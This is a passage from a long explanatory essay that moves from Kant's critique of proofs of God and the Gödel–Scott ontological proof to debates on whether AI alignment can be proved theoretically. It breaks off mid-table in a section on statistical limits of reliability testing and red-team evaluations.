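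This covers every possible starting point, but two different proofs can start from the same place. In 1763, Kant himself argued that nothing would be possible unless something existed to supply the material for possibilities, and that this something must exist necessarily. Like Descartes's proof, this argument uses no experience. But Descartes's proof treats existence as a predicate, and Kant already denied that it is one. So his refutation of three particular proofs does not rule out all others.

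Kant's more general argument applies to any proof of God's existence. Such a proof must establish a synthetic claim about something outside all possible experience, and Kant asks how anyone could "so much as make a beginning" at this. He asks anyone who proposes a new proof to explain where its principles come from and why they hold beyond experience, rather than trying to refute each one in advance.

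The same demand applies to atheists. They can't prove that God doesn't exist, because the question lies beyond anything they can experience. Kant needs this result later, because it leaves room for belief.

### Mathematics and philosophy

One could reply that mathematicians prove synthetic truths without experiments. Spinoza and Christian Wolff tried to give philosophy the same certainty by writing it in the style of geometry. Kant answers them in the *Transcendental Doctrine of Method*, the last part of the *Critique*.

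Kant imagines a philosopher and a geometer who both want to know what the angles of a triangle add up to. The philosopher analyses the concepts of a line, an angle and the number three, and learns nothing new. The geometer draws a triangle with angles A, B and C, extends one side beyond the corner at C, and draws a line through that corner parallel to the opposite side. The parallel divides the outside angle into two parts, one equal to A and the other equal to B. Together with C they make a straight line, so A + B + C = 180°.

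Kant says that mathematicians construct their concepts. A geometer draws a single triangle but uses only features that every triangle shares, so the result holds for all of them. Algebra works similarly, with symbols instead of figures. A philosopher can't construct the concept of a cause or a substance, because only experience supplies examples of either.

Kant goes through the parts of the mathematical method in turn:

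- **Definitions.** A mathematician's definition of a circle creates the concept, so it can't leave anything out. Philosophers work with concepts that people already have, such as right or substance, and can never be sure that they have analysed them completely. People can also define things they invent, such as a ship's clock, but the definition is then only a plan for a clock and doesn't show that anybody can build one.
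- **Axioms.** A geometer can see at once that any three points lie in a plane. "Every event has a cause" isn't evident in this way, and needs an argument about the conditions of experience.
- **Demonstrations.** In a demonstration every step is visible in the figure or the symbols, so errors show up. Philosophers have only words, and must keep returning to their premises to look for mistakes.

Some of this is outdated. The angles of a triangle on the surface of a sphere add up to more than 180°, and since the nineteenth century mathematicians have treated the rule about parallels as an assumption that defines one kind of geometry. They also no longer need to picture anything to prove a theorem. If anything, these changes make Kant's warning about definitions more pressing. A mathematician can change the axioms and study a different structure, but a philosopher can't settle whether God exists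 by choosing axioms.

### Kant's rules for proofs

Later in the Doctrine of Method, Kant says that anyone who wants to prove something by pure reason should first explain where their principles come from and why they expect those principles to hold for the object in question. If they can't, a critic may reject the proof without finding the faulty step.

Kant also says that philosophers should offer only one proof of a claim. A geometer can prove the same theorem in several ways because a figure provides many starting points, but a philosopher arguing from a single concept has only one. So when a philosopher offers ten proofs, Kant suspects that none of them works, since one good proof would be enough. He compares such a person to a parliamentary advocate who has a different argument for each group of listeners.

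Finally, the proof should be direct. An indirect proof refutes the opposite of a claim, which proves the claim only if one of the two must be true. Showing that an object doesn't smell bad doesn't prove that it smells good, because it may have no smell. Kant believed that philosophers who argued over whether the world is finite or infinite made this mistake. Both sides assumed that the sensible world exists as a completed whole, and each refuted the other without supporting its own position.

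### A machine-checked ontological proof

Kurt Gödel, who proved the incompleteness theorem, also worked on an ontological proof, and in 1970 he showed it to the logician Dana Scott. It avoids treating plain existence as a quality, and uses necessary existence instead. In 2013 Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo translated Scott's version into a formal language and had computers check it. It has five axioms about "positive" properties, which Gödel doesn't define:

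1. Of any property and its opposite, exactly one is positive.
2. Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
3. Being God-like, which means having every positive property, is itself positive.
4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

The first stage shows that a God-like being is possible. Suppose some positive property were impossible, meaning that nothing could have it. It would then imply every property, including its opposite. By axiom 2 the opposite would also be positive, which contradicts axiom 1. So every positive property is possible, including being God-like, which is positive by axiom 3.

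The second stage uses essences. An essence of a thing is a property that it has and that necessarily implies all its other properties. Being God-like is an essence of any God-like being. A thing exists necessarily if, in every possible situation, something has each of its essences. By axiom 5, a God-like being would exist necessarily, so if there is one in some possible situation, there is one in all of them. The first stage showed that there is one in some possible situation, so a God-like being necessarily exists.

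The computers confirmed that this conclusion follows from Scott's axioms, and that the axioms are consistent. But Gödel's own manuscript has inconsistent axioms, because his definition of an essence omitted the words "that a thing has". Nothing could have the property of being different from itself, so that property implies every property, and under Gödel's definition it is an essence of everything. A thing could then exist necessarily only if something differed from itself, which is impossible. Yet axiom 5 and the first stage make necessary existence possible. The nonexistence of God, like every other statement, can be derived from this contradiction.

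Philosophers had studied the argument for about forty years without noticing this. The automatic theorem prover LEO-II found it in 2013, and people then took some time to understand the result.

Jordan Howard Sobel pointed out in 1987 that the repaired version implies that every truth is necessary, so nothing could have been otherwise. Let p be any truth, for example that it rained in London yesterday. A God-like being has the property of existing while p is true. Its essence implies all its properties, and something necessarily has that essence, so p is necessarily true. Most people would sooner give up an axiom than accept this, and several philosophers have proposed weaker axioms that avoid it.

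Kant said that algebra protects a proof from error by setting each inference before our eyes. Formalisation gives an argument about God the same protection, and here it uncovered a mistake that experts had missed. But it doesn't make the axioms true. Anyone who doubts, as Kant did, whether a being with every perfection is possible can also doubt axiom 3, on which the proof of possibility depends. The computers showed that the axioms are consistent, but Kant held that consistency is never enough to show that a concept has an object.

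### Regulative ideas

Kant thought the ideas of God, the soul and the world as a whole were useful as long as nobody mistook them for knowledge. He distinguished constitutive ideas, which describe what objects are like, from regulative ideas, which guide people in investigating them. He compared regulative ideas to a point behind a mirror from which light seems to come. Nothing is there, but the illusion helps people see things behind their backs.

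One such idea is that nature forms a single system. Astronomers at first took the planets' orbits to be circles, then found deviations and looked for a related curve that would fit, which led them to ellipses. They extended the idea to the paths of comets and eventually explained all these movements by gravity. They kept looking for a common law because they assumed nature was unified, but they could not infer from that assumption which law they would find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more recent example, the search for a theory that combines general relativity with quantum mechanics, which physicists pursue without a guarantee that one exists.

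Kant says people should study nature as if everything had a necessary first ground, but should never treat anything they find as that ground and stop looking. These two rules would conflict if they were claims about the world, but they are instructions to an investigator, who can follow both.

Kant is unclear about how much he is claiming for the unity of nature. In some places he treats it as a convenient working assumption, but elsewhere he argues that without it people would have no coherent use of the understanding and no adequate test of truth. If people can't do without the assumption, it is hard to see how they can avoid believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Kant as less clear on this than one might like.

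### The doctor's belief and the bet

Kant distinguishes three ways of holding something to be true. A person who has an opinion is aware that the grounds are too weak even for personal conviction. A person who believes is convinced but recognises that the grounds wouldn't compel everybody else. A person who knows has grounds that are sufficient for everyone.

Kant's example of belief is a doctor who has to help a patient in danger without knowing what the illness is. The doctor looks at the symptoms, judges that it is consumption, and treats the patient for it, aware that another doctor might judge better. Kant calls this pragmatic belief, an uncertain belief that someone relies on to choose the means to an end.

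The doctor bases his diagnosis of consumption on the symptoms, and he acts before he has more evidence because the patient is in danger. The need to act doesn't make consumption any more likely. If the treatment were harmful and the patient could safely wait, the same symptoms might not justify giving it.

Kant recommends a bet to test how firmly someone believes something. People who sound completely sure will often stake one ducat (a gold coin) on their opinion but hesitate at ten. If asked to stake the happiness of their whole life, they discover that they don't believe it that firmly.

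This test is rougher than Kant suggests, because a person may refuse to risk ten ducats only because they can't afford to lose them. Modern theorists look at the odds instead. Someone who is indifferent to risk and will stake nine ducats to win one must think they have at least a 90% chance of being right. Either way, a bet measures only how convinced people are, and they can still be wrong. Kant said he would bet everything he had that at least one of the visible planets is inhabited, and he would very probably have lost.

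Kant calls this belief about the planets doctrinal, because nobody could act on it. He also counts belief in a wise author of nature as doctrinal when it serves to guide research. Such beliefs are unstable, he says, and people often lose them when they meet a difficult argument.

### Practical postulates and the main objections

Moral belief is supposed to be firmer because its end isn't optional. A doctor could have chosen another profession, but nobody can choose to be exempt from morality. Kant's argument, which he developed further in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), runs roughly as follows:

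1. Morality requires people to pursue the highest good, a world in which everybody is virtuous and has happiness in proportion to their virtue.
2. People can't have a duty to pursue something impossible.
3. Nature doesn't connect virtue with happiness, and human beings can't do so by themselves.
4. So anyone who accepts the duty must assume a God who makes the connection.

Kant calls the existence of God a practical postulate, a theoretical claim that nobody can prove but that morality requires people to accept. His other two postulates are immortality and freedom. He says a believer should say "I am morally certain" rather than "it is morally certain that there is a God".

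Thomas Wizenmann raised the most direct objection in 1787, arguing that needing something is no evidence that it exists. A man in love with a perfect beauty he has dreamed up may long for her to be real, but his longing gives him no reason to think she is. Kant replied that Wizenmann was right about needs that come from inclination, but that the need for God comes from a moral law that binds every rational being, so it doesn't depend on what anybody wants.

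The reply shows that the need isn't a private wish, but it doesn't turn the need into evidence, since a need that everyone shares can still go unmet. Kant can answer that he never offered evidence, since he had already argued that there can be none on either side. A need shouldn't count when the facts could settle the question, as they could for the lover. But if the facts can't settle it and people still have to decide how to live, he thinks they may decide on the basis of a duty.

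Even then, the duty may not require as much belief as the argument claims. A doctor can do everything to save a patient without believing that the patient will live, as long as recovery isn't known to be impossible. Likewise, people might work towards the highest good while only hoping that it is attainable. A Kantian can reply that few people would keep up the effort for a lifetime without any confidence in the result. That may be true, but it is a claim about human psychology, and people who can keep going on hope alone wouldn't need the postulate.

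Another difficulty is that the argument seems to support only a being with enough knowledge and power to match happiness to virtue, much as the proof from design supports only an architect. Kant says that God must be omniscient to know people's innermost intentions, and omnipotent to bring nature into line with what they deserve. But a judge who knew every human motive wouldn't need to know every truth of mathematics. Some scholars reply that happiness must follow virtue by necessity, not just in every case that happens to arise, and that only a being on which all possibilities depend could guarantee this.

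Other critics worry that belief in rewards would corrupt morality by giving people a selfish reason to behave well. Kant shared this worry and saw it as a reason against people having knowledge of God, since those who were certain of heaven and hell would act from hope and fear. He also insisted that people should regard duties as God's commands because they are binding, not regard them as binding because God commands them.

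The argument doesn't persuade somebody who doesn't care about morality at all. Kant concedes that for such a person God's existence is only a speculative question, and that a stubborn sceptic can resist the arguments from analogy for it. But this person can't prove that there is no God or future life, and Kant thinks the fear of being wrong may still be enough to restrain them.

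## The Kantian argument against a purely theoretical proof of alignment

Kant tried to show that nobody can prove God's existence from concepts alone. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, a LessWrong post, proposes refuting the search for a purely theoretical account of agents in the same way, but doesn't complete the refutation. The post is probably by the pseudonymous writer Fernand0, whose series *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations* deals with the same questions. A notice at the top describes the post as incoherent because its author is in the middle of a major revision.

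The author complains that the goal of agent foundations is so remote that no progress makes it feel any closer. People may conclude that the goal is unachievable, but giving up on it doesn't prove that it is impossible. The author would welcome a proof of impossibility, and thinks that even a failed attempt at one might reveal unexplored directions.

Repeated failure to construct something doesn't prove that the construction is impossible. For some two thousand years people tried and failed to construct, with compass and straightedge, a square with the same area as a given circle. Ferdinand von Lindemann settled the question in 1882 by proving that π doesn't solve any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Every length that a compass and straightedge can produce from a length of 1 does solve such an equation, so the construction is impossible. His proof needed an exact definition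 of the permitted constructions, and nobody has an equally exact definition of a theory of agency.

The post takes only the structure of its argument from Kant:

1. People can define a concept, such as God or agency, to some extent without using particular facts about our universe.
2. They can define it at several levels, which use more or fewer of those facts.
3. It may be possible to list all the levels and all the definitions.
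4. It may be possible to show that each definition has too little content for the proof people want.

The post's numbering jumps from 2 to 4, so a step may be missing. The argument's last two steps are stated only as possibilities, so it is only a plan for a refutation. It also leaves out Kant's more general challenge to explain how concepts could give anyone knowledge beyond experience. That challenge did much to make his case persuasive.

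### From computation to aligned agents

The post illustrates its levels with computation. At the most abstract level, computation is whatever a Turing machine can do, given unlimited time and memory. Complexity theory then sorts solvable problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the input. The next level concerns what anyone can compute in our universe. According to the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, a problem is manageable in practice only if the work grows polynomially. The thesis is a rule of thumb, since a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps needs about 10³⁰ steps even when n is 2. At the lowest level, computation is what particular chips or neurons do.

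The author finds the level of a proposed solution to alignment by asking how much a universe could differ from ours before the solution stopped working. One solution might work in any universe with the same mathematics, while another might depend on our physics. The author says that people could define alignment at several levels, but doesn't go through them. The bank's agent can serve as a test case.

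In pure mathematics, the agent is a rule for choosing actions, and it is aligned if it maximises the expected value of a function u, which scores possible outcomes. Theorems about Löb's obstacle and about regret are part of this mathematics, but they don't determine which u is right. Suppose a theory mentions two outcomes, a and b, and none of its axioms distinguishes them. Swapping the two letters throughout a valid proof then gives another valid proof. So if the theory proved that every aligned agent prefers a to b, it would also prove that every aligned agent prefers b to a. If a means that a customer keeps her savings and b means that a swindler gets them, somebody has to add the axiom that a is better, because it can't be derived from the mathematics.

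Theorems about computational limits also take into account the agent's limited time. Suppose the agent has flagged 60 transfers, each with an estimated loss and an estimated number of staff hours to investigate, and the staff have time for only some of them. There are 2⁶⁰ possible selections, and comparing a billion a second would take more than 36 years. If P ≠ NP, no fast method finds the best selection in every case of this kind, but some fast methods provably come within 1% of the best total. That guarantee is useful for any agent that uses one of these methods, but it doesn't show whether the estimated losses are right.

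The physics of our world sets further limits on what an agent can do. London and New York are about 5,570 km apart, so a signal needs at least 18 milliseconds to travel between them. If a guard in London freezes an account within 10 milliseconds of an alarm, an agent in New York can't learn of the alarm and get a payment order through before the freeze. This holds however intelligent the agent is and whatever it wants. But it doesn't rule out an order that was already on its way, and physical laws alone don't determine whether a payment is theft.

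For one trained network, the definition can include every parameter, and a verifier may be able to prove what the network does on a stated set of requests. The parameters give the definition content, but people get them by training the network and reading the resulting file, so the proof is no longer purely theoretical. Fetzer's objection about the physical machine also applies to this proof, and the proof still leaves out the agent's goals.

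### Whether anyone could list every level

These four levels need not be the only ones, since adding another assumption about our universe gives a new level. One that may matter more for alignment lies between the physics of our world and a single network. It would contain facts about all networks trained by gradient descent on human writing, and a theorem at this level might describe which goals such training tends to produce.

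A similar difficulty arises with the concepts that a theory of agency should cover. The post lists values, coherence, alignment and control, and separates an agent's knowledge of the world from its actions in it. It acknowledges that this list is "far from complete" and that it isn't clear what would ever convince people that it was complete.

The critic may not need a complete list of levels. If each level keeps all the assumptions of the more abstract ones and adds others, anything provable at an abstract level is also provable at the more detailed ones. So showing that a proof is impossible at one level would also rule it out at every more abstract level. The critic could then look for the most detailed level at which the proof is impossible.

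This must stop working at some point. Given the network's parameters, an accurate model of its environment and an exact definition of harm, the concept of an aligned agent is no longer too thin for a proof, although the proof may be far too long for anyone to find. The dispute is therefore about how many facts must go into the definition before a proof becomes possible. The post's author seems to agree, calling the extent the crux in a footnote to the words "to some extent" in the first step.

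### Whether abstract concepts are too thin

The example of computation also counts against the last step of the argument, because it shows that a very abstract concept can have a great deal of content. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape. The lambda calculus, which Alonzo Church invented in the 1930s, has no tape and works by substituting expressions into one another. Yet Turing proved that the two can compute exactly the same functions. He did this by showing how to translate each into the other, without using any facts about physical computers.

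Some theorems about agency are of this kind too. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions, then outcomes can be scored so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected score. One condition is that the preferences are not circular. This is a substantial result about agents in general, but a swindler can meet its conditions as easily as a fraud investigator can.

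Alignment seems to be in a worse position than agency, because reasonable definitions of it disagree. Chaly observes that some researchers define it by human values, while others leave ethics out and define it by human intentions. Suppose a customer insists on sending her savings to a man who has charmed her online. An agent that follows her intentions makes the payment, but one that protects what she values may refuse. Turing's translation showed that the two accounts of computation were equivalent, but no translation makes these two definitions of alignment equivalent.

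This is evidence that "aligned" doesn't yet refer to one mathematical object, but it doesn't show that it never will. "Computable" had no exact definition in 1930 either, and it later got one. Researchers could also drop the word "aligned" and prove separate theorems about each definition.

### What a completed refutation would rule out

A completed refutation would rule out a purely theoretical proof that a particular network satisfies the condition of a conditional theorem, but it would not affect the theorem itself. For example, "If an agent ranks a above b and can bring about either, it brings about a" is still true when a and b are swapped. Kant likewise accepted theorems about triangles that nobody has drawn.

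Few people in agent foundations claim that such a proof is possible, so few may dispute the refutation. The refutation would be more damaging if Fernand0 is right, in the related post *Bunk in AF*, that agent foundations is either possible as a non-empirical field or not a field at all. In the post, Alice is optimistic about the field and Bob is pessimistic. They agree that it contains a lot of bunk and that experiments would improve some of it. But Alice thinks that bunk is normal in a young field, and that any work experiments can rescue was never part of agent foundations. Bob would turn the valuable parts into empirical research and abandon the field. Both therefore reject the popular compromise that agent foundations needs more empirical grounding.

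On this view, refuting pure theory would end agent foundations as a field. But this follows largely from Fernand0's definition of the field, which excludes anything that needs experiments. The argument also overlooks how theorists choose what to define. Turing modeled his machine on a human clerk calculating on paper, who reads only a few symbols at a time. His proofs don't depend on clerks, but the resemblance is a large part of why people cared about the machine. Observations of trained networks could similarly guide a theory of agents without appearing in its proofs.

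A refutation would also not show that any AI system is misaligned. The post is careful about this kind of mistake, and complains that people abandon the task without refuting it. A claimed proof, from the concept of intelligence alone, that every advanced AI must become hostile would face the same objection, because that concept doesn't determine what the AI wants. Kant's argument applies to atheists in much the same way.

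If the refutation were complete and sound, it would show that any definition of an aligned agent that is above a certain level of abstraction has too little content to prove a given trained network aligned. It wouldn't rule out a proof that also uses facts about the network and its surroundings.

### Deriving alignment from Kant's ethics

In another footnote, which the author calls very speculative, the post considers using Kant to prove alignment instead. Kant argued that every free will should act on principles that all free wills could share. Perhaps people could convince a superintelligent AI that it has a free will, then prove ethical theorems to it that it would recognise it should obey. If this worked, reason alone would supply the missing axiom that the customer should keep her savings.

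The AI could accept such a theorem and still ignore it, unless something in its design made it act on its ethical conclusions. It is also unclear whether Kant's ethics can produce theorems. As part of an argument about AI, Chaly says that Kant's ethics can't give even people a complete and final set of rules.

Kant's test for a principle is whether you could will it to be a universal law. The philosopher John Rawls turned this into four steps. First, you state what you intend to do, in what circumstances and for what end. Second, you suppose that everybody is to do the same. Third, you suppose that everybody always does it, as if by a law of nature. Fourth, you work out what the world would be like once the effects had settled. Kant's "kingdom of ends" is a union of rational beings under laws that pass such a test, and Chaly treats this as Kant's name for complete alignment.

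Suppose the bank's agent refuses a suspicious transfer. If its principle is "stop payments that look like theft", a world in which every bank does so seems acceptable. But the agent is also overriding a customer's instructions about her own money, and if every bank did that whenever it saw fit, nobody could rely on a bank account. Both descriptions are true, but they seem to give opposite results. Chaly thinks this problem is general, and weakens five common expectations of Kant's test.

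| Usual expectation | Chaly's weaker version |
|---|---|
| An action has one correct description | It has several |
| There is one correct way to generalise it into a principle | There are several |
| The verdict holds for every agent | It holds for agents who see the situation in a similar way |
| The verdict is final | New information can overturn it |
| People test each principle separately | They test it together with their other principles and beliefs |

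Chaly compares these difficulties with known failures in AI. An agent that learned to collect a coin in a game may go to the coin's old position after somebody moves it, because it generalised from its training in a way that its designers didn't intend. Engineers see this as a fault to remove, but Chaly regards the ability to describe and generalise a situation in new ways as part of human freedom. People will therefore keep revising their values and intentions, so there is no final specification for an AI to match.

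Alignment is then a regulative idea, one that can guide people but that they will never fully achieve. They can reach only partial and temporary agreement, with some risk of error. Chaly also warns against trying to force a complete solution, because if designers gave an AI one supposedly objective description of the world, people might end up adapting to the machine.

### Objections to Chaly's argument

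An act can have several correct descriptions that all lead to the same moral verdict. A swindler's act fails Kant's test whether we describe it as lying to a customer or as taking her savings. To show that alignment is out of reach, Chaly would need evidence that correct descriptions lead to different verdicts in many important cases, not only that an act can be described in several ways. He also concedes that the value of humanity is a fixed core that people can't abandon, though they interpret it differently.

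The argument largely doesn't apply to narrow specifications. A bank can settle what counts as a frozen account, and a proof that no money leaves it doesn't depend on a complete theory of human values. A specification can also allow for changing values by referring to a procedure, for example by requiring the agent to follow the latest rules that customers have approved. People will disagree about what those rules mean, as Chaly could reply, but courts routinely settle such disagreements without a final theory of what people want.

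Calling alignment a regulative idea also creates some tension. Kant thought humanity could gradually approach the kingdom of ends by adding one valid law after another. Chaly rejects both the gradual approach toward the goal and the accumulation of laws, yet he still expects piecemeal improvement. If people never get closer to the goal, it isn't obvious how the idea guides them. Perhaps they can judge that one rule treats customers better than another without knowing what a perfect set of rules would be, but then the comparison, rather than the idea of complete alignment, seems to guide them.

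Chaly also doubts that an AI could take on the role of a moral lawgiver. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, argues that it doesn't have to, because people can align an AI with Kant's ethics even if it isn't a moral agent in Kant's sense. This argument doesn't answer the objection that one action can have several correct descriptions.

If Chaly is right, no complete and permanent specification of human values and intentions exists, so nobody could prove that a system satisfies one, even if mathematicians could prove any fact about a network's behaviour. The refutation of agent foundations has a different basis and would apply even if everybody agreed about values forever.

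Neither argument has had much scrutiny. The Kantian post is an unfinished draft, and a reader who replied to it discussed free will instead of the refutation. Chaly's argument appears in a single article, which the journal accepted five days after receiving it. Other work on Kant and AI is mostly about different questions. The theoretical essays in *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (Kim and Schönecker, eds., 2022) include ones on cognitive science, self-consciousness and the origins of AI.

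## What testing can establish statistically

The simplest way to learn about a particular trained network is to run it and see what it does. Statisticians can use the results to calculate a limit on how often the network fails if the testers chose their requests in the right way, but the results don't show how it will handle a request that nobody tried.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the bank's network has an unknown probability p of failing on a request, and the bank tests it on n requests chosen independently. The network passes them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The bank can rule out any value of p that would make a clean record very unlikely, say less than 5%. The largest p that it can't rule out satisfies

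(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet had an adverse event with a procedure, for samples of more than 30 patients.

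If the network passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If several banks then share the network and send it 100 million transfers a day, that bound would still allow up to 30,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the testers would need about three billion tests without a failure.

The 95% means that a network with a failure rate above the bound has less than a 5% chance of passing, not that 95% of the networks that pass are below the bound. If the bank tests 1,000 networks that each fail on 4 requests in 10,000, about 18 will pass 10,000 tests by luck, and all 18 will have failure rates above the bound.

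The number of possible requests doesn't appear in the formula, so the bound holds even if there are infinitely many. Agarwal is right that a finite set of tests can't show how a system behaves on every one of infinitely many inputs. Sampling avoids this problem because it allows a small share of failures and a small chance of a wrong verdict.

Similar tests provide less evidence than independent ones. If the bank writes one fraudulent request and makes 25 variations of it, a network that refuses the original will probably refuse the rest. To adjust for this, statisticians divide the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of variations per original request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 10,000 tests provide about as much evidence as 2,900 independent ones, and the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to roughly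 1 in 1,000.

### The limits of testing for very rare failures

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that this requirement still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

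In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such a requirement (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, 1993). If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years, on average, for a single failure.

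Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. For a tester who began with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the system runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, this estimate gives the system even odds of running another 1,000 without one, but only a one-in-a-thousand chance of running another million. For even odds over the next billion hours, the tester would first have to observe a billion hours without a failure.

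Finding and fixing bugs yields smaller and smaller gains in reliability, because frequent faults show up early and rare ones remain. In one data set that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Neural networks are even harder to repair this way, because retraining one after a failure can change its behaviour elsewhere. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested.

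Butler and Finelli found an exception when a system receives inputs slowly but engineers can test it quickly. If a system gets one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from a million years to 16 days. Developers can also test much AI software quickly, because they can run thousands of copies faster than real time. A thousand copies of the bank's network, each handling ten requests a second, would complete three billion tests in three and a half days.

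Somebody would then have to decide whether each of the three billion answers was right. A clerk who needed one minute for each would take 5,700 years. The bank could use a program to do the marking, but if the program doesn't recognise some kind of fraud, it will mark every approval of that fraud as correct, however many tests the bank runs. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), reviewing their argument two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue more generally that once faster computers make testing easy, the main doubts concern the testing equipment and the standard of correctness. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can show, since the limit depends on the system and on what else people know about it.

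### Combining prior grounds with test results

A bank that has good reasons to trust a program before testing it should need fewer tests. Bayes' theorem is the natural way to combine those reasons with the test results, but it requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Hardly anyone has grounds for such detailed beliefs, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that a complete distribution often adds assumptions nobody can justify.

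Even distributions meant to express ignorance can give different estimates. After 10,000 tests without a failure, one standard choice gives an expected failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and another gives half that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* adds that a cautious figure can make a later decision worse. For example, if the bank treats the upper limit of 3 in 10,000 as its best estimate, it may keep clerks who make 2 mistakes in 10,000 and reject a network that probably makes fewer.

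In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in a million", instead of a complete prior distribution. Of all the distributions that fit this belief, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and suppose the bank wants to show that the rate is at most a larger number, p₀. The least favourable distribution puts all of θ at exactly ε and the rest just above p₀, where the system is unacceptable but as likely as possible to pass the tests. After n clean tests, the odds that the rate is at most p₀ are

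[θ / (1 − θ)] · [(1 − ε) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

If ε is one in a million and p₀ is one in 10,000, then with 90% prior confidence the bank needs about 7,500 clean tests to reach 95%, compared with the 30,000 that the zero-failure bound requires. With 50%, it needs about 29,700, almost as many as the bound requires. With 10%, it needs nearly 52,000.

The prior belief also has to be stronger than the claim. If the bank is 90% confident that the rate is at most one in 10,000 and wants more confidence in that same limit, clean tests never help, because the least favourable distribution puts the acceptable and unacceptable rates so close together that no test can distinguish them.

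A formal proof can supply the prior belief. If engineers have proved that the code guarding the frozen accounts is correct, and are 90% confident that the proof's assumptions hold, they have 90% confidence in a failure rate of zero. Littlewood and Strigini call this the probability of perfection. They complain that nobody collects data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, so it is hard to tell whether the right figure is 90% or 99%. The engineers may also be firmly confident in the assumptions and still be wrong.

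The fraud network has no such proof, and the bank can't point to a long history of similar networks in similar use. The bank should therefore have only modest prior confidence that the failure rate is very low, so the method gives it little advantage over plain testing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to tests whose results may be correlated, but no such refinement can give the bank the grounds for confidence that it lacks.

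### PAC-Bayes bounds

The zero-failure bound holds only if the bank fixed the network before drawing the tests. It doesn't apply to the past transfers the bank trained the network on, because a network can get those right by memorising them. Learning theorists have proved bounds that do apply to training data, by adding a term that grows with the freedom training had to choose among networks.

In the simplest version, the bank gives every possible network h a weight P(h) before it looks at the data, so that the weights add up to 1. A network with a failure rate above r passes n random cases with a probability of at most e⁻ʳⁿ. Now choose r separately for each network so that this probability equals δP(h), where δ is a small number such as 0.05:

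r(h) = [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / n

The chance that any network with a rate above its own r(h) gets a clean record, added up over all networks, is at most δ. So the bound holds whichever network training produces. If there was only one candidate, P(h) is 1, and setting δ = 0.05 gives 3/n again. If describing the network takes 10,000 bits, P(h) might be 2 to the power −10,000, and a clean record on a million transfers gives a bound of about 0.7%. For a network that takes a billion bits, the formula gives a useless bound far above 1.

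PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this to networks that make some mistakes. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) A common form states that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training cases, the following holds for every distribution Q over networks:

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √{ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / (2n) }

Here P is a distribution over networks that the bank chose before seeing the data, and Q is one it may choose afterwards, such as the trained parameters with a little random noise added. L̂(Q) is the average error rate of networks drawn from Q on the training cases, and L(Q) is their average error rate on new cases from the same source. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training moved Q from P. If Q picks a single network h, the divergence equals ln(1/P(h)), the same term as before.

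For a million transfers, a 2% error rate on them, a divergence of 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.05, so the bank can conclude that the average error rate on new transfers is at most 7%.

This theorem has a complete proof, but it is about sampling. The proof assumes only that the cases are independent draws from one source and that the bank fixed P in advance, so it would apply equally to a table of memorised answers or a machine that tossed coins. It therefore doesn't show which transfers the network gets wrong or why, and the 7% could include every fraud above £10,000.

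### Which claims a red-team result can support

Developers of language models often report how often a red team (testers who try to provoke harmful outputs) succeeds. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such success rates count as measurements of a system's safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts that many published figures are poor evidence, but argues that a test that finds no harmful outputs supports some claims and that people can calculate which.

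The calculation compares two hypotheses: that the model gives a harmful answer to a share p of prompts, and that it does so for only half that share. The popular test set AdvBench has 520 prompts. If p is 1 in 1,000, getting no harmful answers on that many prompts is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. If p is 1 in 100, it is about 1/14 as likely, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate.

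Kaur gives the number of independent prompts, all without a harmful answer, that different claims require:

| What the clean result should achieve | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
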